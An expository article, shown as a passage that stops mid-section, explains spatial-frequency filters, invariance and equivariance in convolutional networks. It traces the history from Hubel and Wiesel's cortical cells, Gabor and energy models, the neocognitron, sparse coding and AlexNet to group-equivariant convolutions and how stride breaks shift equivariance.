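# Frequency-selective detectors, invariance and equivariance in the layers of convolutional networks

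## Filters, spatial frequency, invariance and equivariance

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most common in image recognition, that slides small grids of learned weights across a picture and feeds the results through a stack of layers. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges, patches of colour and texture. In a network trained to name what a photograph shows, later layers respond to larger features such as wheels or dog heads.

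Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or colour alternates across an image. In a photograph of a hummingbird in sharp focus against a blurred background, the tiny feathers on the bird's head alternate between light and dark every few pixels, while the background's brightness changes slowly, over dozens of pixels. The bird's outline is therefore also a border between high and low frequency.

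That border is a useful clue for a classifier. A green bird in front of green leaves may be almost the same colour as the leaves, but the difference in focus is still visible along its outline. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of the photograph classifier InceptionV1, describes a group of units that respond to such borders and includes the hummingbird as an example. The clue is fallible because the same units can respond where the frequency changes but no object ends.

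### What a convolutional layer computes

A layer that connects every pixel of a 1000 × 1000 greyscale image to every cell of an output grid of the same size would need 10¹² weights. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* shows how two restrictions reduce that number. Each output value depends only on a small window of pixels around its position, and every position uses the same weights. With a 3 × 3 window, the layer needs only nine weights for an image of any size.

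The small grid of weights is called a kernel, or filter. At each position, the layer multiplies every pixel in the window by the weight in the matching place, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The results form a map of how strongly each spot in the image matches the kernel's pattern. A colour image has three values per pixel, so its kernel has one slice for each colour, and the sum runs over all three slices.

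One pattern is not enough, so a layer holds many kernels, and each produces its own map, or channel. Researchers who study the inside of networks also call a channel a unit or a neuron. In symbols, the response of channel o at position (i, j) is

H[o, i, j] = ReLU( u[o] + Σ K[o, c, a, b] · X[c, i + a, j + b] )

Here X is the input, K holds the weights, u[o] is the bias, and the sum runs over the input channels c and the offsets a and b within the window. ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A 3 × 3 layer that turns a colour image into 64 channels has 9 · 3 · 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters. The next layer takes those 64 channels as its input, just as this one takes the three colour channels. Stacking layers in this way widens the receptive field, the part of the original image that can affect one response. Training sets the weights in the kernels.

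Networks also shrink their maps through striding and pooling. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the height and width of the output. Pooling replaces each window of a map with its maximum or average. It handles each channel separately and has no learned weights. In global pooling, the window covers the whole map, so only one number per channel remains.

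### How the signs of weights select a frequency

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, borrow two words from neuroscience for the signs of weights. An active input raises the response through a positive, or excitatory, weight and lowers it through a negative, or inhibitory, one. The pattern of signs largely determines which spatial frequencies a kernel passes, and a single row of pixels is enough to show why.

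The kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 averages each pixel with its neighbours, while [−1, 2, −1]/4 subtracts the neighbours from the pixel, so its centre excites and its surround inhibits. *Filtering Part II*, a set of lecture slides by Jagersand, compares the second kernel to the wiring of the retina, where light on one receptor excites the cell below it while horizontal connections suppress signals from the surround. The kernel and the retinal circuit both respond best to a small isolated dot.

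Now feed in a wave cos(ωn), where n counts pixels and ω is the angle through which the wave advances from one pixel to the next. By the addition formula for cosines, the two neighbours of pixel n add up to 2 cos ω · cos(ωn). The first kernel therefore returns the same wave multiplied by (2 + 2 cos ω)/4, or

(1 + cos ω)/2.

The second kernel has the opposite sign on the neighbours, so its factor is

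(1 − cos ω)/2.

This factor is the filter's gain, and its values across all frequencies make up the filter's frequency response. The table lists the gain at the lowest possible frequency, at the midpoint of the range, and at the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent. The last column gives the magnitude of the gain, |sin ω|, for a third kernel, [1, 0, −1]/2.

| Wave along the row | ω | [1, 2, 1]/4 | [−1, 2, −1]/4 | [1, 0, −1]/2 |
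|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats every four pixels: 1, 0, −1, 0 | π/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Flips at every pixel: 1, −1, 1, −1 | π | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first kernel is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. The second is a high-pass filter, which does the reverse. Their gains add up to 1 at every frequency because the kernels add up to [0, 1, 0], which copies the input. Together they split a row of pixels into a smooth part and a detailed part that add up to the original row.

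Over a region where every pixel has the value a, a kernel returns a times the sum of its weights. The weights of [1, 2, 1]/4 add up to 1, so the region is unchanged. The weights of [−1, 2, −1]/4 add up to zero, so the output is zero whatever the value of a, which explains the zeros in the top row of the table. Adding the same brightness to every pixel in a window does not change the output of a zero-sum kernel, so it responds only to differences between pixels. The lecture notes *Convolutional Nets* give a two-dimensional example, a 3 × 3 kernel for vertical edges with a column of 1s on the left and a column of −1s on the right. The columns cancel over flat colour but produce a large positive number where a bright region meets a dark one on its right.

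We can also build the high-pass kernel from the difference between neighbouring pixels, the kernel [1, −1]. The textbook chapter *Image Derivatives* shows that this kernel has a gain of 2 sin(ω/2). Taking the difference twice, flipping the sign and dividing by four gives [−1, 2, −1]/4. Squaring the gain and dividing by four again gives (1 − cos ω)/2. So the high-pass filter measures how much the slope of brightness changes at a pixel, and its output is zero on a steady ramp from dark to light as well as in a flat region.

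A kernel whose weights sum to zero is not always a high-pass filter. For example, the weights of [1, 0, −1]/2 sum to zero, but the kernel also outputs zero for the fastest wave, because pixels two steps apart in that wave are equal. Its gain peaks between zero frequency and the frequency of the fastest wave, so it is a band-pass filter. Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade at their edges, are also band-pass filters.

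The signs of a filter's weights determine its broad character, but positive weights do not guarantee a clean low-pass filter, because their relative sizes also matter. The plain average [1, 1, 1]/3 removes a wave that repeats every three pixels but passes the fastest wave at a third of its amplitude, with its sign flipped. The textbook chapter *Blur Filters* demonstrates the effect on a photograph with checkerboard noise. A 3 × 3 plain average leaves some of the checkerboard behind, while the two-dimensional version of [1, 2, 1] removes it completely.

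### Invariance and equivariance

Both terms describe what happens to a response when somebody transforms the input. Write x for an image, g for a transformation such as a shift of three pixels to the right, gx for the transformed image, and f for the function that a layer or a network computes. The response is invariant to g if it stays the same:

f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if it changes in a matching, predictable way:

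f(gx) = g f(x).

The g on the right-hand side of the second formula acts on the responses. When the image moves three pixels to the right, the map of responses does too. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which g acts on the responses by leaving them unchanged.

A row of eight pixels illustrates both properties. The row wraps around to avoid borders, so the last pixel is next to the first. The input's brightness is constant in one stretch and alternates rapidly in another. The right-hand column starts with the same input shifted two pixels to the right.

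| Step | Original | Shifted by two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 4 |
| After [−1, 2, −1]/4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 2, −2, 1 | −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, −2, 2 |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 |

When the input shifts two places, the filter's output shifts two places too. So does the ReLU's output, because ReLU treats every position alike. Both steps are therefore equivariant to shifts. The maximum is 2 in both columns and would be 2 for any other shift around the ring, so it is invariant. It shows that the row contains sharp detail, but not where.

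An average over the ring would also be invariant, but without ReLU it is 0 for every input, including both columns here. This is because the average of a filtered ring equals the average of the input times the sum of the weights, which is 0 for this filter. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) makes the general point that a convolution followed directly by global average pooling collapses into the pooling and adds no effective depth to the network. With ReLU in between, positive and negative swings no longer cancel. The average becomes 1/2, and it rises with the amount of fine detail in the row.

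Sharing weights makes a linear layer equivariant to shifts, and is the only way to do so. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* proves this with an input in which a single pixel is lit, so that the output lists the weights leading out of that pixel. If the lit pixel moves one place, an equivariant layer must output the same list shifted by one place, so all pixels must have the same weights. For a row of eight pixels with zeros on either side, sharing cuts the number of free weights from 64 to 15, and using a window of three pixels cuts it to 3.

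The pooling in the middle of a typical network falls between invariance and equivariance. The chapter *Pooling* gives the example of a 4 × 4 map with one active cell, pooled by taking the maximum over 2 × 2 blocks with a stride of 2. Moving the active cell from the first column to the second does not change the pooled map, but moving it on to the third shifts the pooled response to the next block. Half of all one-pixel shifts therefore leave the pooled map unchanged, so pooling provides some tolerance of small shifts but not full invariance. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) starts from this shortfall. Coarse sampling can also turn fine detail into a false coarse pattern, an error called aliasing.

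Olah and colleagues apply the same formula to rotation, using ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 that each respond to the same curve at a different orientation. When the image is rotated around a point, the strongest response there passes from one unit to the next. Here g reorders the ten responses. This equivariance is approximate because the architecture doesn't enforce it, whereas shared weights do enforce equivariance to shifts.

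The term "invariant" means little unless one specifies the transformation. A unit that detects fine texture might respond equally to feathers at any angle, which would make it invariant to rotation, while its feature map still shifts as the bird moves across the frame.

### Why a network needs both

A classifier should end up invariant to many things, such as which side of the picture a hummingbird is on, but a network that discards position too early loses information it may need. Suppose every channel of the first layer led straight into a global maximum. On the ring, a row with texture in its first half and smoothness in its second is a shifted copy of the row with the halves exchanged. Every shift-invariant response is therefore the same for both rows, and the network cannot distinguish them. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* sets a similar problem as an exercise, in which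 an image shows a digit in one of the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid and the task is to name the cell. A network that averages each channel over all positions cannot do this, although the maps contained the answer before averaging.

If a network kept only the maximum response of each of its eye, beak and wing detectors, it would lose the arrangement of these parts along with their positions. It could not distinguish a bird from a collage of the same parts in the wrong places.

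Kvinge and colleagues prove that if the first part of a network is exactly invariant to some group of transformations, the whole network is too, whatever layers follow, because later layers that receive identical inputs for two images produce identical outputs. But a network can be invariant as a whole even when neither its first part nor its second part is. So a network can keep information about position through many layers and use it to combine features before discarding it.

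Detecting the border around the hummingbird calls for both invariance and equivariance. The response to fine texture should not depend much on the angle of the feathers, so invariance to rotation helps. But the border is defined by fine texture on one side and blur on the other, and a unit can respond to that arrangement only if the maps below it preserve the positions of both.

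## From cells in the visual cortex to learned first-layer filters, 1959–2012

The brain contains filters with excitatory and inhibitory regions, which physiologists found long before engineers trained networks with similar filters. In a cat, signals from the retina travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). Cells in the retina and the relay have round receptive fields with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, or the reverse. Because these fields are round, a slit of light that crosses one has much the same effect at any angle.

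### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1 while they showed patterns of light to anaesthetised cats. They began with round spots, which excited retinal cells well, but the cortical cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, one cell fired "like a machine gun" in 1958 as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. The cell was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's straight edge.

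Hubel and Wiesel (1959) described 45 cells in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. They mapped most receptive fields by moving a small spot of light and noting where it raised or lowered the cell's firing rate. The excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side instead of in rings. One cell had a narrow upright strip of excitation with inhibition on both sides. A vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, made it fire strongly. A horizontal slit of the same size had no effect, because it covered a small part of the strip and larger parts of the inhibitory flanks. A spot that covered the whole field had no effect either. The cell behaved like a kernel with a preferred orientation and weights that sum to zero.

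These inhibitory regions differ from a network's negative weights. Light in an inhibitory region lowers the cell's firing rate, but Hubel and Wiesel pointed out that the cell might be losing excitation it normally receives. They could not distinguish this from an inhibitory connection using their recordings.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells from 40 cats into two groups and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within each region, and the two kinds of region oppose each other. A map of these regions made with small spots of light roughly predicts the cell's response to any other shape. The response depends on both the position and the angle of the stimulus. Tilting the most effective slit of light by more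 than 5° to 10° usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

The other 70 cells were complex, and no such map could predict their responses. They also responded only to a particular orientation, but the position of the stimulus could vary. One of them responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16° long if the light side was on the left. An edge with the light side on the right suppressed the cell, and diffuse light over the whole field had no effect.

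Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme with two steps. In the first, several relay cells whose round receptive fields lie along a straight line excite one simple cell in the cortex. The simple cell therefore has an elongated field and prefers slits along that line. In the second, several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but staggered fields excite one complex cell. An edge at that orientation activates at least one of the simple cells wherever it falls within the complex cell's field, so the complex cell responds.

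They rightly called the scheme tentative, since they had inferred it from receptive fields without tracing any connections. They supported it with anatomical evidence that cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns running through the depth of the cortex, and that the fields within a column are staggered about as much as the scheme requires. Direct evidence came much later, in 2026, when Ding, Tran and colleagues reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that neurons in mouse V1 are on average more invariant than the neurons that send them input.

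In terms of invariance, the first step creates selectivity and the second gives some of it up. Hubel and Wiesel noted that this was unusual, because selectivity had increased at each earlier stage of the visual pathway, while complex cells were less selective than their supposed inputs. They suggested that this change could be useful because a higher-order cell receiving input from complex cells could recognise a shape even when the shape shifted position.

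### The Gabor formula

A simple cell's map of excitation and inhibition often resembles a Gabor filter. The Gabor function produces the fading stripes by multiplying a wave by a bell curve. In the form that Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, used, the weight at position (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πx′/λ + ψ )

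where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The two rotated coordinates run across the stripes and along them.

| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| λ | Sets the wavelength, the distance from one light stripe to the next. The preferred spatial frequency is about 1/λ. |
| θ | Turns the whole pattern. At θ = 0 the stripes stand upright. |
| ψ | Slides the stripes under the bell curve. At ψ = 0 a positive stripe sits in the middle. At 90° a border between a positive and a negative stripe sits there. |
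| σ | Sets the width of the patch across the stripes. |
| γ | Sets the patch's shape. At γ = 1 it is round, and at γ = 0.5 it is twice as long as it is wide. |

The ratio of σ to λ controls how narrow a band of frequencies the filter passes. For a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) at the preferred angle with frequency f, the response is very nearly proportional to exp(−2π²σ²(f − 1/λ)²). If σ is half of λ, a grating with one and a half times the preferred frequency produces 29% of the best response. Doubling the patch's width, so that σ equals λ, reduces this to less than 1%. But the wider filter's response also gives the position of the stripes less precisely. No filter can be arbitrarily precise about both frequency and position, and the Gabor function is a compromise between the two.

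Gabor functions fit many simple cells well, as *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* notes, though V1 also has cells with no preferred orientation. In mice, Ayzenshtat and colleagues found that a cell's preferred orientation shifted when they showed gratings coarser or finer than its preferred frequency, by 23° on average for coarser gratings and 18.5° for finer ones. An ordinary Gabor filter does not capture this, because it prefers the same orientation at every frequency. In their model, tilting the filter's bell curve by 30° relative to its stripes reproduced the shift, at least qualitatively.

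### The energy model

A Gabor filter's response depends on a grating's phase, the position of its light and dark bars within one cycle. The response is large and positive when the light bars fall on the filter's positive stripes. When the grating shifts by half a cycle, the light bars fall on the negative stripes and the response is equally large but negative. In between, the response passes through zero, even though the grating's contrast hasn't changed. A complex cell, unlike a Gabor filter, responds at every phase.

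Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, obtained this behaviour from two filters that have the same position, orientation, wavelength and bell curve, but whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. Engineers call these filters a quadrature pair.

The first filter has weights E(x) cos kx, where E(x) is the bell curve and k = 2π/λ. A grating of phase φ is cos(kx + φ), which equals cos φ cos kx − sin φ sin kx by the addition formula. When we multiply this by the weights and sum over x, the second term's contributions cancel because they have opposite signs on the two sides of the centre. The first response is therefore A cos φ, where A is the sum of E(x) cos² kx.

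The second filter has weights −E(x) sin kx. This time the first term cancels, which leaves sin φ times the sum of E(x) sin² kx. If the bell curve covers a reasonable part of a cycle, this sum is almost exactly A as well, and the second response is A sin φ. Squaring both responses and adding them gives

(A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)² = A²

whatever the phase. Adelson and Bergen call this quantity energy.

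Two kernels from the previous section do the same for a row of pixels. For a wave with phase φ that repeats every four pixels, [−1, 2, −1]/2 returns cos φ and [1, 0, −1]/2 returns sin φ.

| Phase φ | [−1, 2, −1]/2 | [1, 0, −1]/2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With this small pair, the sum of squares is independent of phase at only one frequency. For a wave that repeats every six pixels, the gains are 0.5 and 0.87, so the sum varies between 0.25 and 0.75 with the phase. A pair of Gabor filters keeps its two gains balanced over the whole band it passes.

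If we plot the two responses as a point on a plane, sliding the grating moves the point around a circle of radius A. The pair is therefore equivariant to phase, while the energy, the squared radius, is invariant to it. Squaring and adding the responses discards the angle, and with it the information about where the bars are.

Adelson and Bergen wanted to explain how people see motion, so their filters extend over time as well as space. As a grating drifts, its phase changes steadily and each filter's output oscillates, but the energy stays constant, as does the response of many complex cells. The energy is also the same for a light bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a light one, but it depends on contrast. A weak response can therefore come from a faint grating at the preferred frequency or a strong grating at another one, and Adelson and Bergen proposed comparing several channels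 to tell these apart.

Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a biological version would need four simple cells instead of two filters, with one cell for the positive half and one for the negative half of each filter's output. The filter pairs do not have to be perfectly matched. Adelson and Bergen remark that shifting a filter sideways by a quarter of a cycle produces a rough quadrature partner, and the staggered simple cells in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme could supply such partners.

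### Borders between textures

A single linear filter with a positive half and a negative half responds strongly to some borders. In a chapter on texture perception, Landy and Graham give the example of a bright sky above darker trees. But the filter fails where two textures have the same average brightness, as a sharp bird and a blurred background may. To explain how people see such borders, vision scientists in the 1980s used models that filter the image, rectify the result, and filter again.

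In this example, a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 4 on the left and stays at 2 on the right. The table shows the four pixels on each side of the border. Its last column gives the output of a second, coarser filter, which subtracts the average of the four right-hand pixels from the average of the four left-hand pixels.

| Step | Left of the border | Right of the border | Coarse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
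| Input | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| After [−1, 2, −1]/4 | −2, 2, −2, 1.5 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0, 2, 0, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.875 |

As on the ring of pixels in the previous section, the high-pass filter's positive and negative outputs cancel in the average. Adding more linear filters doesn't help, because two linear filters in a row are equivalent to one whose gain at each frequency is the product of their gains. If the first removes slow variation and the second removes fast variation, almost no signal passes through both.

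Rectification breaks this rule because it creates slow variation from fast variation. A sine wave of amplitude A has an average of zero, but its average becomes A/π after ReLU and A²/2 after squaring. The second filter can then detect changes in the amount of texture just as an ordinary edge detector detects changes in brightness.

Bergen and Adelson (1988), in *Early vision and texture perception*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that filters tuned to size might be enough to explain why people easily see a patch of small Xs among Ls. A more elaborate explanation was that the visual system has special detectors for features such as crossings. When Bergen and Adelson adjusted the sizes of the letters so that size-tuned filters responded equally to both letters, the border between the Xs and Ls became hard to see, even though only the Xs had crossings.

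The model in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms* (Malik and Perona, 1990) first applies a bank of symmetric filters and half-wave rectification, the operation now called ReLU in neural networks. Strong responses then suppress weak ones at the same or nearby positions, and wide filters with a positive and a negative half detect where the remaining responses change. Malik and Perona designed each stage by hand to imitate human vision, and their result did not imply that a network would learn the same stages from labelled photographs.

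### The neocognitron

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer in Tokyo, built a working network based on Hubel and Wiesel's suggestion that higher-order cells might pool over complex cells. He called it the neocognitron. It alternates between layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, and layers of C-cells, named after complex cells.

An S-layer consists of several planes. All the cells in one plane detect the same pattern, each at a different position, which is the weight sharing of a modern convolutional layer. Each S-cell adds up its excitatory inputs and receives an inhibitory signal that grows with the overall activity in its window, so it does not respond when the window contains much besides its pattern. Negative results become zero. A C-cell collects the outputs of a small group of neighbouring S-cells from one plane and responds if any of them is active. The next S-layer detects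 arrangements of these features.

Each C-layer therefore tolerates a small shift, and this tolerance accumulates from layer to layer. Because Fukushima pooled in stages rather than over the whole image at once, the later S-cells could still distinguish a stroke on the left from one on the right. Layers that detect more complicated patterns tolerate more variation in the position of each part.

The neocognitron learned without labels. When an S-cell responded more strongly than its competitors, the learning rule strengthened the connections from its active inputs and made the same change for every other cell in its plane. The connections to C-cells stayed fixed. In Fukushima's simulation, the network learned to separate the digits 0 to 4 despite shifts and modest distortions. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with shared weights on handwritten digits using backpropagation,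 which adjusts all the weights to reduce errors at the output. But digits are simple black strokes, and these experiments did not show which filters a network would learn from photographs.

### Gabor-like filters from natural images

Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave an answer in 1996 without training a classifier at all. They looked for a set of small patterns, called a dictionary, from which they could reassemble patches of natural images while using only a few patterns for each patch. This is sparse coding. For a patch z, patterns wᵢ and coefficients xᵢ, a typical version minimises

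‖z − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖² + β Σ log(1 + xᵢ²)

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many patterns, and β sets the balance between the two. A single coefficient of 3 and nine coefficients of 1 have the same sum of squares, but the first adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty, while the nine together add 9 log 2, or about 6.2. So the method favours patterns that can represent a patch with one or two large coefficients. Photographs contain many short stretches of edge, and one small oriented pattern can describe such a stretch, while it would take many waves that fill the whole patch.

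The patterns that emerged were small, oriented and striped, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. According to Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) in *Structuring Sparsity*, the result supported an older hypothesis that the brain encodes what it sees efficiently. The result shows that the statistics of natural images and a preference for sparseness are enough to produce such filters, but it doesn't show whether the cortex acquires its filters this way.

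The dictionaries also contained many near copies of one edge pattern at different positions, angles and sizes. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images (or, One Gabor to Rule them All)*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) describe a model that learns a single pattern, u. Every dictionary entry is a copy of u that has been stretched horizontally and vertically, rotated, and then shifted horizontally and vertically. The program draws between 500 and 4,000 combinations of these transformations at random and keeps them fixed. During learning, it traces the reconstruction error back through each transformation and adds up the corrections to u.

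Bergstra and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The single pattern began as random noise and became a Gabor-like edge. Training with 500 copies of the pattern took about ten minutes, compared with a few hours for ordinary sparse coding. The model also needed about half as many non-zero coefficients to reach the same error on new images. A hundred training images were more than enough to learn the edge pattern.

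The comparison favours the single Gabor partly because data were scarce. Ordinary sparse coding has to learn each copy separately, and with 5,000 images its larger dictionaries memorised some of the training pictures. The experiment shows how much data the known transformations save, but not whether one pattern would still do better with far more images. Bergstra and colleagues also chose the five transformations themselves, and none of them changes colour, so the model could not have discovered that a network might benefit from the same filter in several hues.

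A year later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its first layer has 96 kernels, each 11 × 11 pixels with three colour channels. The researchers printed these kernels as small pictures. Many were Gabor-like stripes at various angles and frequencies, and others were blobs of colour or borders between two colours.

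The network ran on two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. The kernels on one processor were mostly colourless, while those on the other were mostly coloured. Krizhevsky and his coauthors reported that this split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

AlexNet's training rewarded correct labels and included neither a sparseness penalty nor a Gabor formula. Its striped filters therefore suggest that edges at particular frequencies are useful for recognising objects as well as for describing images compactly. Weight sharing made shifted copies of a filter unnecessary, but the first layer still contained rotated and rescaled copies. Olah and colleagues point out that this repetition inspired, or could have inspired, architectures with more symmetry built in.

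They also give a practical reason why researchers studied the first layer so much more than the others. Its weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can view them as images. This doesn't work as well for the second layer. Each of AlexNet's 256 second-layer kernels has 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 weights, which apply to the outputs of 48 first-layer channels rather than to three colours. A picture of one 5 × 5 slice shows where the output of a certain stripe filter raises or lowers the kernel's response, but not what the 48 slices detect together.

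By 2012, vision scientists had proposed several ways a second layer might use Gabor filters. It could combine different phases, as a complex cell does; researchers later identified "complex Gabor" units in InceptionV1. It could also pool over nearby positions, or compare the amount of texture on two sides of a border. AlexNet's weights determined which of these operations its second and later layers performed, but nobody had yet worked this out.

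## Symmetry built in, tested, and broken by subsampling, from 2015

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that neither convolution and pooling nor training on random crops makes a classifier's output independent of small shifts. Engineers had assumed for decades that convolution and pooling were enough, and Fukushima wrote that moving a pattern did not affect the neocognitron's last layer at all. Later engineers were also confident because they trained networks on random crops of each photograph, which presented the same object at many positions and sizes.

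Before that, research on symmetry in networks concentrated on rotations and flips. Two influential papers mentioned the exceptions to shift equivariance only in passing, one as "boundary and sampling effects" and the other as "edge-effects", although both boundaries and sampling turned out to matter.

### Fitting a map between two responses

The first of these papers asked what a flip or a rotation does to the responses inside a trained network. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write φ(x) for a layer's responses to an image x, and look for a map M such that

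φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

for every image. The existence of some M proves little. If a layer keeps enough information to reconstruct the image, one could always reconstruct it, transform it and compute the responses again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M to be simple, a linear map plus a constant, and the same for all images.

Their M first moves each response to the position where g sends it. It then replaces the responses at each position with weighted sums of the responses from all channels in a small neighbourhood. For a quarter turn, an ideal M would move the responses of a vertical-edge channel to their new positions and assign them to the horizontal-edge channel.

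To fit M, Lenc and Vedaldi fed transformed photographs into the first layers of AlexNet, applied M to the output to undo the transformation, and passed the result to the remaining layers. They then adjusted M to reduce the classification error. AlexNet's first guess is wrong for 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs flipped upside down. The table shows how much M reduced the added error at each depth, and what share of channels could be left unchanged by M without making classification much worse.

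| Position of M | Error, upside-down flip | Error, quarter turn | Invariant channels, left-right flip | Invariant channels, upside-down flip | Invariant channels, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75% | 75% | – | – | – |
| After layer 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 55% | 44% |
| After layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 18% | 11% |
| After layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 62% | 34% | 31% |
| After layer 4 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 32% | 26% |
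| After layer 5 | 51% | 53% | 99.6% | 18% | 22% |

After the first layer, a linear map recovers almost all of the lost accuracy, so the early responses change in a predictable way. Deeper layers are harder to correct. Almost every channel in layer 5 is invariant to left-right flips, which rarely change what a photograph shows. Invariance to upside-down flips and quarter turns does not build up across layers in the same way, and AlexNet's training did little to encourage it.

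The low errors do not prove that M reproduces the right responses. From layer 3 onwards, maps that Lenc and Vedaldi fitted to the responses came closer to them than maps fitted to the labels, but classified worse. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method handles only affine transformations (such as rotations, shifts and rescalings), needs an optimisation for each one, and gives results that are hard to interpret. Later measures such as the Lie derivative avoid the fitting.

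### Copying each filter at four rotations

AlexNet learned its rotated filters from data, whereas Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, built the rotations into the architecture. They pointed out that if an ordinary network happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, the stack of maps is equivariant to rotation even though no single map is. Their layer, the group convolution, guarantees these copies. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, here shifts and quarter turns. A larger group adds mirror images.

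In the first layer, the network applies every learned filter at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, producing four maps per filter. Rotating the image by 90° rotates each map by 90° and moves the four maps one place around a cycle. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors behave similarly, but the symmetry here is exact.

The second layer takes more care, because its inputs now have orientations of their own. Suppose a vertical edge excites a unit that detects an upright curve. Then a horizontal edge must excite the unit for the same curve lying on its side, and by the same amount. If W(a→b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T turns a unit into its copy a quarter turn further on, the rule is

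W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

For kernels of a single pixel, the rule fills a table of sixteen weights with just four numbers, p, q, r and s.

| | To 0° | To 90° | To 180° | To 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0° | p | q | r | s |
| From 90° | s | p | q | r |
| From 180° | r | s | p | q |
| From 270° | q | r | s | p |

The weight between two units depends only on the angle between them. With 3 × 3 kernels, each entry becomes a grid of nine weights that also rotates by a quarter turn with each copy, and the number of independent weights falls from 144 to 36. Ordinary weight sharing follows the same rule, with T as a one-pixel shift. Researchers later found weights in InceptionV1 that roughly follow the rule for rotation, although nobody had imposed it.

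A network that classifies images regardless of their angle has to discard orientation at some point, and Cohen and Welling tested whether to do so early or late. They used a standard set of 62,000 randomly rotated handwritten digits and kept 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer network misread 5.03% of the test digits. A group-convolutional network with about as many weights, which took the maximum over the four rotations only after its last convolution, misread 2.28%. The best earlier result was 3.98%. A third network took the maximum after every layer and misread 3.21%. Discarding orientation early was therefore better than having no built-in symmetry, but it also discarded the relative angles of the strokes.

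Group convolutions also helped with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. In a 44-layer network, rotated and mirrored filters reduced the error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When training included random flips and small shifts, the reduction was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these figures. It reports higher errors but larger reductions, from 13.10% to 8.06% without the flips and shifts and from 7.66% to 5.78% with them.

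The method suits images with no natural upright position, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applied it to microscope images of tissue. The method needs fewer weights but no less computation, since each rotated copy still produces its own map. On a square grid of pixels, it is exact only for quarter turns and reflections.

### Why stride breaks equivariance to shifts

Cohen and Welling also noted that a map subsampled with a stride of 2 remains equivariant only to shifts by an even number of pixels. A row of four pixels that wraps around shows how odd shifts break equivariance.

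| Step | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Keep every second pixel | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
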